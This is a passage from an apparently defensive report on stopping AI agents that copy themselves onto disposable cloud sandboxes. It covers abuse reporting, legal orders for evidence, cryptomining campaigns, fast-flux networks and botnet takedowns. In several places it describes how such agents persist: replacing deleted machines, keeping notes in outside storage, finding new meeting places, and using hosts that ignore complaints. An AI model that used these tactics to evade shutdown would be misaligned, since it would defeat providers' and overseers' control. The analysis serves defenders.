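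A provider could instead save a snapshot automatically whenever its detector raises an alarm. The imaginary provider in the previous section started 10 million sandboxes a day and got 10,989 alarms, only 9% of them real. At 8 gigabytes of memory each, saving every sandbox would take 80,000 terabytes a day, which is far too much. Saving only those that set off an alarm would take about 88 terabytes a day, and a large provider could keep each day's snapshots for a week. A false alarm would then use some storage and briefly pause an honest customer's sandbox, instead of cutting the customer off.

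Taking these snapshots would also be a serious intrusion on privacy, because the memory of nearly 10,000 harmless sandboxes, including passwords, would go into an evidence store every day. A provider would have to encrypt the snapshots, limit who could open them and delete most of them within days. Even so, this seems the most practical way to keep evidence from machines that expire before anybody can look at them.

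### Getting records from other countries

The wholesaler's trail leads to five outside companies, which could be in five countries. They may help voluntarily, which is often fastest, as when Hugging Face recovered logs from the agents' outside launchpad while still stopping the attack. But a company may refuse to give a stranger its customer's records, and privacy law may require it to refuse. The wholesaler then has to sue or involve the police.

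Traditionally, police who wanted records from abroad had to go through the other country's authorities. The European Commission has put the average wait at about ten months, far longer than most of the logs in the table last. Investigators therefore try to have the records preserved first. US authorities can send a US provider a preservation request without a court order. The provider must then keep the records it already has for 90 days, and the authorities can renew the request for another 90. A request cannot recover a sandbox that has already expired, so its value depends on what the provider had logged.

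The US CLOUD Act of 2018 followed a dispute over emails that Microsoft stored in Ireland. Under the act, a provider subject to US law must produce data it controls in response to a valid US order, even if the data is on a server abroad. The act also allows agreements that let foreign police send orders directly to US providers. The UK and Australia have each signed one.

The EU's e-Evidence Regulation has applied since 18 August 2026. It lets authorities in one member state send an order for records directly to a provider's office or legal representative in another. This includes providers based outside the EU that offer services there. The provider normally has ten days to produce the records, or eight hours in an emergency such as an imminent threat to life. Authorities can also order a provider to preserve data for 60 days and can extend this by 30. Orders for stored content, or for most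 traffic records, need a judge's approval and a sufficiently serious offence, which specifically includes attacks on computer systems.

If the wholesaler were in Belgium and the file host in Germany, Belgian authorities could probably get the operator's text file within two weeks of asking. They might have more trouble getting the agent's notes from a US storage company. The company's European representative could receive the same order, but US law generally bars US providers from giving stored content directly to a foreign government without an agreement under the CLOUD Act. The EU and the US began negotiating one in 2019. The restriction is looser for non-content records, such as the account holder's name and login addresses, so investigators may learn who rented the storage well before they can read what the agent kept there.

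Investigators can use both laws to get copies of records, but disabling the infrastructure takes separate court powers. Neither law lets a victim issue an order, so the wholesaler should report the intrusion on the day it finds it. The report should include the account names, addresses and exact times, because a provider that handles millions of sandboxes a day will struggle to find the right one from a description of what the sandbox did.

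## How do cloud providers find and close abusive accounts?

Cloud providers learn about abusive accounts from complaints and their own monitoring. A provider can close an account within minutes of deciding to, but the decision can take days. In the meantime, an operator can keep replacing the machines that the provider deletes. Stopping the operator from creating machines is therefore more effective than deleting them faster.

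### From complaint to closure

The furniture wholesaler's logs show the internet addresses the intruder used to read its customer tables. Public registers list who holds each block of addresses and where to send complaints, so the wholesaler can identify the sandbox provider and write to its abuse desk.

Abuse desks at large providers receive many automated and duplicate reports, so software usually sorts them before a person reads any. The wholesaler should include a few lines from its log in its report and state the time zone, because the provider may since have given the IP address to another customer.

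Staff then verify the complaint by matching the address and time to an account and checking their own records for connections to the wholesaler. They can't rely on the report alone, because anyone can send a false complaint to knock a competitor offline. The account's age and payment history also help them decide how cautious to be.

Unless the case is urgent, the provider next notifies the customer. Google Cloud's standard terms allow it to suspend a customer who has not corrected a violation within 24 hours of a request. AWS asks customers to answer abuse notices within 24 hours. A 24-hour deadline is reasonable for a firm with a badly configured website, but the wholesaler's intruder would use another 360 sandboxes in that time, and the notice would warn the intruder's operator. Both companies can suspend an account sooner in an emergency.

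If staff are fairly sure but not certain that an account is abusive, they can limit how many machines it can create or block its outbound connections. They can quickly undo either step if they are wrong. Suspending the account goes further, stopping its machines and blocking its logins and keys. Deletion should come last, after the provider has saved any evidence that investigators may need.

Providers hesitate most to suspend an account when an intruder has taken over a legitimate customer's machine. In one such case, in July 2026, Modal's *A note on the Hugging Face agent incident* stressed that the agents had used a customer's application and had not compromised Modal's platform. Suspending the customer's account punishes the victim and could take a shop or a clinic offline. It is usually better to isolate the affected machine, revoke any credentials stored on it and leave the rest of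 the account running.

### Do complaints work?

Detailed complaints speed up cleanup. *Do Malware Reports Expedite Cleanup?* (Vasek and Moore, 2012) describes an experiment on websites that were spreading malware. Within a day of a detailed notice, 32% of the sites were clean, compared with 13% of sites that received no notice. After 16 days, the figures were 62% and 45%. Notices with little detail had about the same effect as sending no notice.

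The sender's reputation seems to matter less. *Understanding the Role of Sender Reputation in Abuse Reporting and Cleanup* (Çetin et al., 2016) compared detailed reports sent from an individual, a university and an established anti-malware organisation, and found no evidence that the better-known senders got better results. Complainants can also make a report easier to handle. *Uncovering the Role of Support Infrastructure in Clickbait PDF Campaigns* (2024) describes sending each abuse contact all its links in one spreadsheet.

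Hosting companies have done badly at detecting abuse that nobody has reported. For *The Role of Web Hosting Providers in Detecting Compromised Websites*, Canali, Balzarotti and Francillon (2013) rented websites from 22 companies and staged five kinds of attack on them. The vast majority of the companies noticed nothing in 25 days, although free tools could have detected most of the attacks. These were cheap web hosts more than a decade ago, so large cloud providers today probably do better.

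Response times vary widely. In 2019 abuse.ch, a Swiss project that collects reports of malicious sites, reported that sites distributing malware stayed up for more than eight days on average. In a 2007 study, Moore and Clayton found that ordinary phishing sites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords, had a median lifetime of about 20 hours but a mean of about 62 hours, because a minority stayed up much longer.

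All these studies measured websites, which have to stay in one place for victims to find them. A sandbox that runs for four minutes will be gone before anybody reads a complaint about it, so the complaint is useful only if the provider acts on the account that ran the sandbox.

### Mining on other people's machines

Criminals were using disposable cloud accounts in bulk well before AI agents could. Most of them wanted to mine cryptocurrency, which means earning digital coins by running calculations on computers. Mining rarely earns enough to cover the rent on cloud machines, but it can be profitable when someone else pays.

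*The Discovery of a Massive Cryptomining Operation Leveraging GitHub Actions* (Morin, 2022) describes a campaign that Sysdig named PURPLEURCHIN. Sysdig's software had flagged suspicious behaviour in a container image on Docker Hub, a public library of such images. Researchers traced the campaign to more than 130 images and to over 30 accounts on GitHub, 2,000 on Heroku and 900 on Buddy, three services that let people run a limited amount of code for free.

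The operators had automated almost everything, with separate containers to open accounts, receive the confirmation emails, start the miners and track the earnings. They used each GitHub repository for only a day or two. Some repositories disappeared while Sysdig was watching, but Sysdig could not tell whether GitHub had removed them or the operators had abandoned them after using up the free allowance.

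The campaign turned out to be much larger. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, analyzed more than 250 gigabytes of the campaign's container data in *PurpleUrchin Bypasses CAPTCHA and Steals Cloud Platform Resources*. It named the group Automated Libra and counted over 130,000 accounts, 100,723 of them on Heroku. Sysdig had found about 2% of that number, though the group opened some of the others later. At its peak in November 2022, the group was creating three to five GitHub accounts a minute. Unit 42 traced the group's activity back to August 2019, three years before Sysdig reported it.

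The group also left bills unpaid, probably by using fake or stolen payment cards. One of the largest unpaid balances Unit 42 found was only $190, though it suspected others were much larger. A provider may not think a $190 debt alone is worth investigating.

Morin estimated that earning $137 this way would take several thousand free accounts and about $103,000 worth of GitHub's resources, so GitHub would lose about $750 for every dollar the miner earned. Miners accept this because they don't bear the loss, but the low earnings limit how much effort the scheme is worth. An agent that uses the computing power itself does not have to turn it into coins, so the same accounts could be worth more to it. The free GitHub machines had two processor cores and 8 gigabytes of memory, enough for a copied harness but not for the weights of a large model.

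Providers had begun to restrict free computing before Sysdig's report. Morin describes puzzles meant to stop automated sign-ups and requirements for a valid credit card. PURPLEURCHIN defeated several of these. In May 2021, GitLab, a competitor of GitHub, began asking new free users for a payment card before they could run code on its machines. Heroku announced in August 2022 that it would end its free plans, saying that its staff were spending "an extraordinary amount of effort" on fraud and abuse. The plans ended that November, which also cut off the students and hobbyists who had used them honestly.

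In AMBERSQUID, a campaign that Sysdig disclosed a year later, the miners used AWS accounts whose owners would have to pay the bill. Sysdig found the campaign while analysing more than 1.7 million container images from Docker Hub (Brucato, 2023, *AWS's Hidden Threat*). A scan of the files had found nothing suspicious, and the mining became obvious only when researchers ran the container.

AWS requires approval before a customer can greatly increase its use of ordinary virtual machines. AMBERSQUID avoided triggering that check by spreading its cryptocurrency mining over several less closely watched services. Brucato calculated that the standard scripts would cost a victim $2,244 a day, and that a larger attack could cost more than $10,000. The wallets whose values he gives had received about $18,300 in total, which one victim of the standard scripts would lose in a little over eight days.

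AMBERSQUID also shows why responders should not begin by deleting machines. They would have had to find the miners in every service, and the scripts restarted some jobs that had stopped. The scripts also created new roles (sets of permissions) in the account, so responders would have had to remove those as well as revoke the stolen credentials.

### Why faster deletion is not enough

If an operator creates machines at a steady rate, a simple formula known as Little's law gives the average number running at any time:

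**live machines = creation rate × average lifetime**

| New machines an hour | Average time before closure | Live machines |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 hours | 240 |
| 20 | 1 hour | 20 |
| 20 | 5 minutes | About 2 |
| 5 | 12 hours | 60 |
| 0 | Any | 0, once the existing machines are gone |

Closing machines after one hour instead of 12 cuts the operator's live machines by 92%, to 20, which greatly limits what the operator can do. The provider still has to close 480 machines a day. It can bring the number of live machines to zero only by blocking the creation of new ones, because closing them after five minutes still leaves about two, and a single agent may need only one. The wholesaler's intruder always has one sandbox, because it creates 15 an hour and each lasts four minutes.

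The formula uses the mean lifetime, so a few overlooked machines can offset the quick closure of many others. Suppose the provider closes 95% of the machines after an hour but misses the other 5% for ten days. The mean lifetime is then almost 13 hours and about 259 machines are live, more than if the provider had closed every machine after 12 hours. A provider that reports only its median response time would miss this problem, because the median is still one hour.

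The same calculation gives a rough idea of how large PURPLEURCHIN could get. Morin puts GitHub's free allowance at about 33 hours of running time per account each month. If the group kept creating four accounts a minute, or 240 an hour, and GitHub closed none of them before they used their allowance, it could keep about 8,000 machines running continuously.

To stop new machines from being created, a provider has to block whatever the operator uses to order them. If all 20 machines an hour come from one account, suspending that account stops the orders. If the operator is using a stolen key, revoking the key also stops them, and the customer's account can stay open. An operator who opens another account is harder to stop, because the provider needs to find what the accounts have in common, such as a payment card, an email domain or a container image.

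Many of the PURPLEURCHIN GitHub usernames that Sysdig published combine the words "web", "app" and "linux" with long strings of eights. The miners also connected to relay servers that the operators controlled. A provider could have searched for other accounts contacting the same relay and closed them together.

Limits on new accounts also help by capping the damage before anyone investigates. Suppose an operator opens ten accounts a day, the provider closes each after 12 hours on average, and a new account can run only two machines until it has paid its first bill. The operator will have about five live accounts and ten machines at a time. Honest new customers will sometimes have to wait for more capacity, but that seems acceptable.

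### Should providers check who their customers are?

Most providers ask new customers for an email address and a payment method, but the information they collect varies. The US Commerce Department proposed a common standard in January 2024. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) explains that foreign attackers rent American machines and quickly move to new ones. Under the proposal, US companies that rent out computing infrastructure would have to verify the identity of their foreign customers and make sure that foreign resellers did the same. A provider could apply for an exemption if it ran a good enough programme to deter abuse.

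The proposal has not become law. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI legislation, lists it as not enacted in a March 2025 copy, and no final version appears to have followed. In January 2025 President Trump revoked one of the two orders behind the proposal, which covered resellers and reports on the training of large AI models. The identity checks for providers' own foreign customers rest on the other order, from January 2021.

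A separate US rule on remote access to advanced chips took effect on 19 November 2026, but it would rarely affect an agent on rented machines. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains in its summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), that exporters need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides a large amount of computing to companies based in China or certain other countries. The threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 processors. Air and colleagues' replicating agents needed only two high-end processors for their largest Qwen model.

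The identity proposal drew objections on privacy, cost and effectiveness. CDT (2024), a digital rights group, warned that collections of sensitive customer data would attract attackers. It also argued that the proposal would let the government obtain some records without the subpoena, court order or warrant that US law requires. i2Coalition (2024), which represents internet infrastructure companies, called the scope too broad and said there was little evidence that the rule would work. Companies had told the Commerce Department that compliance would be expensive and that foreign customers might move to providers elsewhere.

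ITIF, a technology policy institute, questioned in *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) whether the checks would have stopped Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group that used valid accounts. The Institute for Security and Technology added in *IST Submits Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Regulation* that attackers could pretend to be American or recruit an American to sign up for them. Feldgoise and Dohmen, in *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*, still called the checks "an important step" despite their limitations.

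The most serious objection to identity checks is that attackers can use valid accounts. AMBERSQUID ran in accounts that already belonged to somebody else, so a check at sign-up would not have affected it. But identity checks would make it harder to open accounts by the thousand, as PURPLEURCHIN did, and models struggled with them in the UK AI Security Institute's replication tests. A sensible compromise would be to ask for proof of identity only when a new customer wants many machines or AI processors. That would spare most small customers and concentrate the checks where an impostor could do the most harm.

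The EU has concentrated on how providers handle complaints. Since February 2024, its Digital Services Act has required hosting companies, including cloud providers, to offer an electronic way to report illegal content. They must confirm receipt of each report, decide on it in a timely and objective way, and tell the sender the result. If they restrict a customer, they normally have to give that customer reasons. A provider that ignores a sufficiently precise report can lose its protection from liability for the content.

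The act sets no general deadline in hours for these decisions, and it does not require providers to search for illegal content themselves. It applies more clearly to stored content, such as a fake login page or a malicious file, than to the wholesaler's problem, which is a sandbox that sends requests to somebody else's database. The wholesaler should therefore also cite the provider's terms of use, which almost certainly prohibit this.

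### Hosts that ignore complaints

Some companies rent machines to criminals and deliberately ignore complaints, which is known as bulletproof hosting. An operator who rents from such a company can make the average lifetime in the formula as long as they like. A copied harness could run on such a host, but an agent that carries its own weights would have more trouble finding the processors it needs there.

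Governments have responded with sanctions. In February 2025 the US, the UK and Australia sanctioned Zservers, a Russian host that had supplied the LockBit ransomware group, and Dutch police took 127 of its servers offline the next day. The US sanctioned another Russian host, Aeza Group, in July, and all three countries sanctioned a third, Media Land, in November. Sanctions make it illegal for companies in those countries to do business with the host, which can cut it off from banks, suppliers and network connections.

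But a host can change its name almost as easily as a miner can open another account. According to the US Treasury, Aeza responded to the sanctions by moving its internet addresses to Hypercore, a company registered in Britain. The US and the UK sanctioned Hypercore too, more than four months after the US sanctioned Aeza.

Bulletproof hosts also depend on ordinary providers. *Study on Domain Name System (DNS) Abuse* (2022) found offshore resellers that claimed to use the infrastructure of some large, well-known hosting companies. An ordinary provider may therefore receive complaints about a customer who is renting its machines out to dozens of criminals. Closing one machine at a time will then achieve little. If the reseller keeps ignoring complaints, the provider should end the contract.

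In November 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners published *Bulletproof Defense*, a guide to dealing with these hosts. It recommends that network operators keep lists of malicious addresses, watch for unusual traffic, share what they find, and avoid overly broad blocks, which may affect honest customers on the same networks. It also recommends that internet providers verify the identity of people who want to lease infrastructure.

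### Sharing warnings between providers

When a provider closes an account, it often has information that would help other providers find the same operator. PURPLEURCHIN used several platforms at once, so a list of its container images from one platform could have helped the others. Providers already exchange some information through public lists of malicious IP addresses and common formats for abuse reports, but the lists are of limited use against machines that change addresses every few minutes.

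The US proposal would have let providers meet its abuse-deterrence standard partly by joining a consortium. The Institute for Security and Technology preferred this approach to the identity checks and suggested that providers in allied countries might eventually join the consortium. The approach has the advantage of covering both American and foreign customers, and it can factor in account activity after sign-up.

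Sharing also spreads mistakes. If a provider wrongly labels a customer as abusive and five others copy the decision, the customer could lose access to most of the market without knowing whom to ask. Providers should share the evidence and an expiry date with each label, and each should check its own records before closing an account. They should take particular care with payment details, because an ordinary hash does not hide a card number well when a computer can try every possible number.

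*Study on Domain Name System (DNS) Abuse* recommends that independent researchers measure each hosting company's rate of abuse and that companies keep it below a set limit. It notes that very cheap servers attract both honest and malicious customers, so a company that competes on price has little reason to add checks unless its competitors do too. The measurements would have to account for company size, because the biggest companies will receive the most complaints even if they respond well.

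In the wholesaler's case, the most useful warning would go from the sandbox provider to the company that hosts the controlling program. The sandbox provider's records show which address sent the orders for new sandboxes. If it shares that address and the times of a few orders, the hosting company can find and suspend the account, and the orders will stop until the operator sets up the program elsewhere.

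## How did fast-flux networks survive the loss of their machines?

Fast-flux networks kept working because visitors reached them through a domain name, which the operators could point at different machines every few minutes. From about 2007, criminals used thousands of infected home computers this way to keep fake bank pages and illegal pharmacies online. Removing the computers one at a time achieved little, so defenders turned to the companies that control domain names. An AI agent on disposable cloud machines can replace its machines just as easily, but it may have no single domain name that anyone can suspend.

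### From a name to an address

The domain name system (DNS) turns a name into a numerical internet address. When somebody types in a .com name, their computer sends it to a resolver, usually one run by their internet provider. The resolver finds out which name servers are responsible for that name from the .com registry, which keeps the master list of .com names. It then gets the website's address from one of those name servers. The owner of the name chooses its name servers through a registrar, the company that sold the name.

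Each DNS answer has a lifetime, during which the resolver can reuse it. A short lifetime means more lookups, but it lets the owner move the site quickly. Most names lead to only one or two addresses. *Detecting Bot Detection* (2026) looked up a million popular domains, and the 893,411 that returned an address had an average of 1.65 each.

### Rotating the machines, then the name servers

In single flux, the operator infects a large number of computers with a program that relays traffic. The name servers give out the addresses of a few of these computers, set to expire quickly, and then give out a different few. A victim's browser connects to one of the infected computers, which fetches the page from a hidden central server and passes it on. The security researcher Jose Nazario called this server the "mothership" (CircleID, 2008). If somebody cleans one of the computers, the page stays up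 because the domain name already leads to others.

*Measuring and Detecting Fast-Flux Service Networks* (Holz, Gorecki and colleagues, 2008) describes thearmynext.info, a domain name from a spam email. A lookup returned five IP addresses on home broadband lines in the US, Germany and Portugal, and another lookup ten minutes later returned five completely different ones. Another domain, which spread the Storm Worm malware, led to more than 50,000 addresses in four weeks.

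Single flux leaves the name servers as a fixed target, so in double flux the operator rotates their addresses too. ICANN, which coordinates the domain name system, describes an example in its *SSAC Advisory on Fast Flux Hosting and DNS* (2008), where DNS records have lifetimes of three minutes. The addresses listed for the name servers belong to infected computers, which forward each question to a hidden name server. The operator's software replaces those addresses in the registration records every three minutes and separately rotates the website's addresses. Avalanche, a criminal network that police dismantled in 2016, used double flux.

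Fast flux made sites harder to remove but did not make them very reliable. Holz and colleagues looked up 33 fast-flux names every five minutes for seven weeks. About 4.4% of the lookups failed, compared with 0.01% for well-known legitimate sites.

Fast flux is still in use. *Fast Flux* (2025), an advisory from the US National Security Agency, CISA, the FBI and agencies from three allied countries, lists the Hive and Nefilim ransomware attacks and the hacking group Gamaredon among recent cases. Some bulletproof hosts now sell fast flux as an extra. One advertised that only its customers' stand-in addresses would be blocklisted, while their real servers stayed "clean".

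### A supply of fresh names

If a registrar suspends the domain name, rotating the machines behind it no longer helps. Some malware therefore includes a domain-generation algorithm, which calculates a list of names from something every infected machine can look up, such as the date. The machines try the names until one works. The operator can run the same calculation and needs to register only one name on the list. The Conficker worm made this method famous in 2008 and 2009.

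Suppose the algorithm produces 500 names a day. An operator who registers one a day at $10 each spends $3,650 a year. To shut the operator out completely, defenders have to block all 182,500 names generated that year, which may be spread over registries in many countries. But once defenders extract the algorithm from a copy of the malware, they can calculate next month's names as easily as the operator can. They can then ask registries to block the names, or register some themselves and point them at a sinkhole, a server that records which infected machines connect to it.

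The method also produces many failed lookups. If each machine tries the 500 names in random order and only one exists, it will try about 250 on average before finding it. Defenders can look for machines with many failed lookups, especially of names that resemble random letters. Some ordinary software can cause false alarms, though. For years, Google's Chrome browser looked up a few random names whenever it started, to check whether the network was faking answers.

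Storm Worm used a similar calculation without domain names. Its machines looked up instructions on a file-sharing network, using keys calculated from the date and a random number, which allowed 32 keys a day. Holz's doctoral thesis describes finding the keys either by studying the program's code or by running it repeatedly in a closed environment and recording its searches. His team then published large numbers of junk entries under one of the keys. Storm's own entries almost disappeared from normal search results within minutes, but returned when the flooding stopped.

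### Counting addresses and networks

Holz and colleagues worked out a way to recognise a fast-flux name from just two lookups. The second has to come after the first answer has expired, so that the resolver fetches a new one. The method counts the distinct addresses in the two answers, and the distinct networks those addresses belong to. A network here means a part of the internet under one operator, such as an internet provider. The formula is:

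**flux score = 1.32 × addresses + 18.54 × networks**

A score above 142.38 marks the name as fast flux. Holz and colleagues chose the weights and threshold that best separated 128 confirmed fast-flux domains from 5,803 benign ones. They also tried including the number of name servers, but its best weight was zero.

Like a fast-flux network, a content delivery network (CDN) puts many machines behind one name. It keeps copies of websites on servers around the world and sends each visitor to a nearby one. When Holz and colleagues looked up images.pcworld.com, which used the CDN company Akamai, they got two addresses, both on Akamai's network.

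| Name | Addresses | Networks | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| thearmynext.info, first answer only | 5 | 4 | 80.76 | Below the threshold |
| thearmynext.info, both answers, if they cover 7 networks | 10 | 7 | 142.98 | Just above it |
| thearmynext.info, both answers, if they cover 8 networks | 10 | 8 | 161.52 | Above it |
| images.pcworld.com | 2 | 1 | 21.18 | Far below it |

The paper lists the networks only for the first answer from thearmynext.info. The second answer has to add at least three new networks for the name to count as fast flux. It probably adds four, because only one of its five addresses closely resembles an address in the first answer. The method would have missed this name if it had used the first answer alone.

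A new network adds about 14 times as much to the score as a new address. A domain name needs 94 addresses to cross the threshold if they are all on one network, but only eight if each is on a different network. This weighting makes sense because a CDN chooses where to put its servers, while a fast-flux operator has to use infected computers wherever they are.

How long a DNS answer stays valid is a much worse guide. Akamai's answer was valid for 20 seconds and the fast-flux name's answer for 600 seconds, so a detector that checked only for short lifetimes would have picked Akamai's name. Holz and colleagues used lifetime only to rule out names whose answers lasted half an hour or more.

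### Why honest sites set off the alarm

The score classified 99.98% of domains correctly when Holz and colleagues tested it on held-back parts of their sample, making about one mistake in 5,931 domains. But at the same error rate, it would misjudge about 180 of the 893,411 popular domains that returned addresses in the 2026 study. Many of those would probably be CDN customers, because a large CDN has many addresses, changes them often and may place servers inside other companies' networks. Blocking one of them could cut a company off from its bank or email.

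Later detectors reduce these errors by watching for longer. *Fast Flux Service Network Detection via Data Mining on Passive DNS Traffic* (Lombardo, Saeli and colleagues, 2018) describes one that reads the lookups a company's own computers make. It first removes popular sites and known CDNs, then compares each remaining name with up to 30 days of its history. In the data used to set it up, no CDN name had addresses on more than five networks, while the paper cites 30 to 60 as typical for fast flux.

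The detector also measures how much the set of addresses changes. It divides the total number of different addresses seen by the average number in each period of an hour or more, then subtracts one. A CDN that uses the same ten addresses in every period scores zero. A fast-flux name that shows ten addresses per period but 200 overall scores 19.

Reading existing traffic is also more discreet than repeatedly looking up a suspicious name, which may send queries to the criminals' own name servers. But lookups can reach more of the network. For *Measurement and Analysis of Global IP-Usage Patterns of Fast-Flux Botnets*, Hu, Knysz and Shin made lookups from 240 places on four continents and compared the answers.

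*Command & Control* (2014), a review of how malware communicates, calls detecting fast flux "a simple process". The NSA advisory, published 11 years later, describes quickly distinguishing it from legitimate activity as an ongoing challenge. Both can be right, because an analyst can check one suspicious name in a few minutes, but an internet provider has to judge millions of names without disrupting the legitimate ones, which are the majority. The advisory sensibly recommends putting expected CDN services on a list of exceptions, but this does nothing about criminals who use those services themselves.

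### How long phishing sites lasted

The best measurements of how much fast flux helped its users come from early 2007. For *Examining the Impact of Website Take-down on Phishing*, Moore and Clayton (2007) checked thousands of reported phishing sites twice an hour for about eight weeks. Around half of the reports concerned one group, the rock-phish gang. It ran up to 20 fake bank sites at a time behind a small pool of relays, then began to use fast flux during the study.

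| What they tracked | Number | Mean lifetime (hours) | Median lifetime (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary phishing sites | 1,695 | 62 | 20 |
| Rock-phish domains without fast flux | 421 | 95 | 55 |
| Fast-flux domains | 57 | 196 | 111 |
| Addresses behind the fast-flux domains | 4,287 | 139 | 18 |

Fast-flux domains had a mean lifetime about three times that of ordinary phishing sites, and a median lifetime nearly six times as long. But the rock-phish gang was better organised than most phishers, so this comparison probably overstates the effect of fast flux. A fairer comparison is between the gang's domains with and without fast flux, where the technique roughly doubled both the mean and the median. The fast-flux sample is still small, though, and some registrars may have been slower than others.

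The typical fast-flux machine lasted 18 hours, slightly less than an ordinary phishing site. Moore and Clayton note that defenders usually ignored these machines, so many probably disappeared because their owners switched them off. The domain typically lasted six times as long as each machine behind it.

The extra days meant more victims. Moore and Clayton estimated that an ordinary phishing site caught about 18 people if it came down within a day, and eight more for each further day. At that rate, a site would catch about 30 people in 62 hours and about 75 in 196 hours. Moore and Clayton had no visitor figures for fast-flux sites, which may have attracted more people. A later study, *Temporal Correlations between Spam and Phishing Websites*, found that fast-flux attacks accounted for 68% of phishing spam.

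### Why defenders turned to registrars

The rock-phish gang replaced machines much more readily than domain names. In the gang's original system, which did not use fast flux, Moore and Clayton found a correlation of 0.74 between the number of machines that disappeared on a given day and the number the gang added, compared with 0.34 for domain names. They suggest that the gang had automated the replacement of machines but still bought domain names by hand. Fast flux then made removing the machines almost entirely impractical, because the gang used hundreds of them a week.

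ICANN's advisory similarly found the following year that attempts to stop fast flux by dismantling botnets (networks of infected computers) were "not effective". Machines were infected faster than they could be cleaned, and most of their owners were private individuals who did not know that anything was wrong. A registrar or registry can instead stop a domain name from working by putting it on hold, however many machines are behind it. Resolvers may keep an old answer until it expires, but with fast flux that usually takes only minutes.

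The advisory also lists ways to make double flux harder without suspending anything. Registrars can verify who is requesting a name server change, block automated changes, limit the number of changes per day or set a minimum lifetime for name server records, such as 30 minutes. With 180-second lifetimes, an operator can move the name servers 480 times a day. A 30-minute minimum reduces that to 48. A registrar can also freeze a suspicious name's settings and record the operator's attempts to change them, so investigators can trace those attempts.

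Registrars had reasons to hesitate before suspending a domain name. Fast flux is not illegal in itself, and suspending a name means breaking a contract with a paying customer on a stranger's complaint. Moore and Clayton found that the gang's .hk and .cn names lasted much longer in the first month the gang used those endings than they did later, apparently because the registrars needed time to understand the problem. A criminal could exploit this by moving to an inexperienced registrar. Since April 2024, ICANN's contracts have required registrars and registries to act on well-evidenced reports of phishing, malware and botnets. This requirement covers endings such as .com, but not country endings such as .cn.

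Defenders also neglected one of the gang's weakest points, its name servers. The gang's original sites failed completely only once during the study, when all the addresses of those servers stopped working. Yet nobody was systematically suspending the separate domain names that the gang had bought for them.

The infected machines were still useful as evidence. Holz and colleagues point out that an internet provider with an infected machine on its network can send that machine a request and watch where the machine forwards it. This can lead to the hidden server, whose loss would take down every site that depends on it.

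### How far the comparison with AI agents goes

Fast-flux operators, like agents on short-lived cloud machines, treat machines as replaceable. A fast-flux domain name may point to a different address every three minutes, but the infected computers stay in their owners' homes and often come back into use, so defenders can build up a list of them. Such a list is of little use against agents in cloud sandboxes, because the sandboxes' addresses soon pass to other customers.

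| | Fast-flux network | Agent on disposable cloud machines |
|---|---|---|
| Machines | Infected home computers | Rented or stolen cloud machines |
| Who can remove a machine | Its owner or internet provider | The cloud provider |
| What has to last | A domain name and a hidden server | Access to machines, stored notes and a model |
| Who can disable that | The registrar, the registry or the server's host | The cloud, storage and model providers |

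An AI agent spreading across cloud machines is in some ways easier to stop than a fast-flux network. A cloud provider can delete its own machines and close the account that ordered them, but no company controlled the thousands of home computers that fast-flux networks used.

Counting networks works less well for detecting the agent, because cloud machines tend to come from a few large providers, whereas fast-flux addresses were scattered across many networks. If the 11 Cloudflare addresses in the intrusion that Sysdig observed were on one network, their flux score would be only 33. The formula was designed to score domain names, but Elastic's alert for one access token in use from several addresses applies the same idea to a credential.

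The biggest difference between a phishing site and an agent is that victims have to be able to find the site, so it needs a public name that lasts at least as long as the spam that advertises it. An agent doesn't need to be found, because it makes its own connections to the systems it attacks and to wherever it keeps its notes. The public services that the agents used in July also had names, but too many honest customers relied on the services for anybody to suspend those names.

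An agent can also choose a new meeting place. Malware with a domain-generation algorithm uses a fixed calculation, so defenders can work out where it will go next. They can't do that with an agent that looks for any website where it can leave a message. But agents that work together still have to find the same place. If they lose contact without an agreed fallback, they may have to search for one another, and defenders can watch the obvious places.

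Access to a model is the closest equivalent to the domain name when the model runs on somebody else's servers. If the model provider cuts off the furniture wholesaler's intruder, none of its replacement sandboxes will work, just as a fast-flux site becomes unreachable for every visitor when the registrar suspends its name. The operator can then switch to another provider, as the rock-phish gang did by buying more domains. An agent that carries its own weights lacks this weak point, but it needs far better machines than the home computers that relayed phishing pages.

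## Which botnet takedowns lasted, and why did others fail?

Takedowns have usually cut criminals off from the computers they had already infected, but have rarely stopped them from infecting more. The gang behind Gameover Zeus never got its old network back, but it began building another within six weeks. Emotet and Qakbot also returned as new networks, and TrickBot barely stopped. Whether a takedown lasted depended mostly on whether the operators had a second way to reach the infected machines and whether they were free to start again.

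### How a sinkhole works

In many botnets, infected computers look up a domain name to find the server that sends their instructions, so whoever controls the name can intercept the botnet's traffic.

Defenders analyse a copy of the malware to learn which domain names it contacts. They register any that are still available and ask registrars, registries or a court for the rest. They point all the names at a sinkhole, a server of their own. Infected computers then connect to the sinkhole instead of the criminals' servers, and it records each computer's IP address and the time. Defenders sort the addresses by network and send them to internet providers and national response teams, which can warn the owners. Shadowserver, a non-profit foundation that runs many sinkholes, also has its own registrar for malicious names, so defenders don't have to persuade a commercial registrar to keep them.

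A sinkhole gives defenders control of the botnet's traffic, a count of the victims and a list of whom to notify, but it doesn't remove the malware. Many botnets accept only commands signed with the operator's secret key, so defenders can reply to the infected machines but can't send them a valid command to delete the malware.

The count is also inexact. In *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015) studied nearly six years of sinkhole logs from the Conficker worm. The logs contained 223 million different addresses for 2009, although estimates of the number of infected machines that year ranged from 5 to 13 million. One computer can appear many times because internet providers keep giving their customers new addresses, while several computers behind one router appear as one. Asghari and colleagues reduced the repeat counting by counting addresses hour by hour.

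Defenders also have to keep paying for the domain names they register to block a botnet. In late 2008 Srizbi, a large spam botnet, lost its control servers when their hosting company went offline. The security firm FireEye registered the domain names that the infected machines would try next, but could afford to do so for only about two weeks. The operators then regained control, according to The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study for the US Department of Homeland Security.

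### Blocking Conficker's domain names

Conficker began spreading through a Windows flaw in November 2008. Each day, every infected machine generated the same 250 domain names and tried them all. In early 2009, Microsoft, ICANN, domain registries and researchers formed a working group to register or block every name before the operators could use it.

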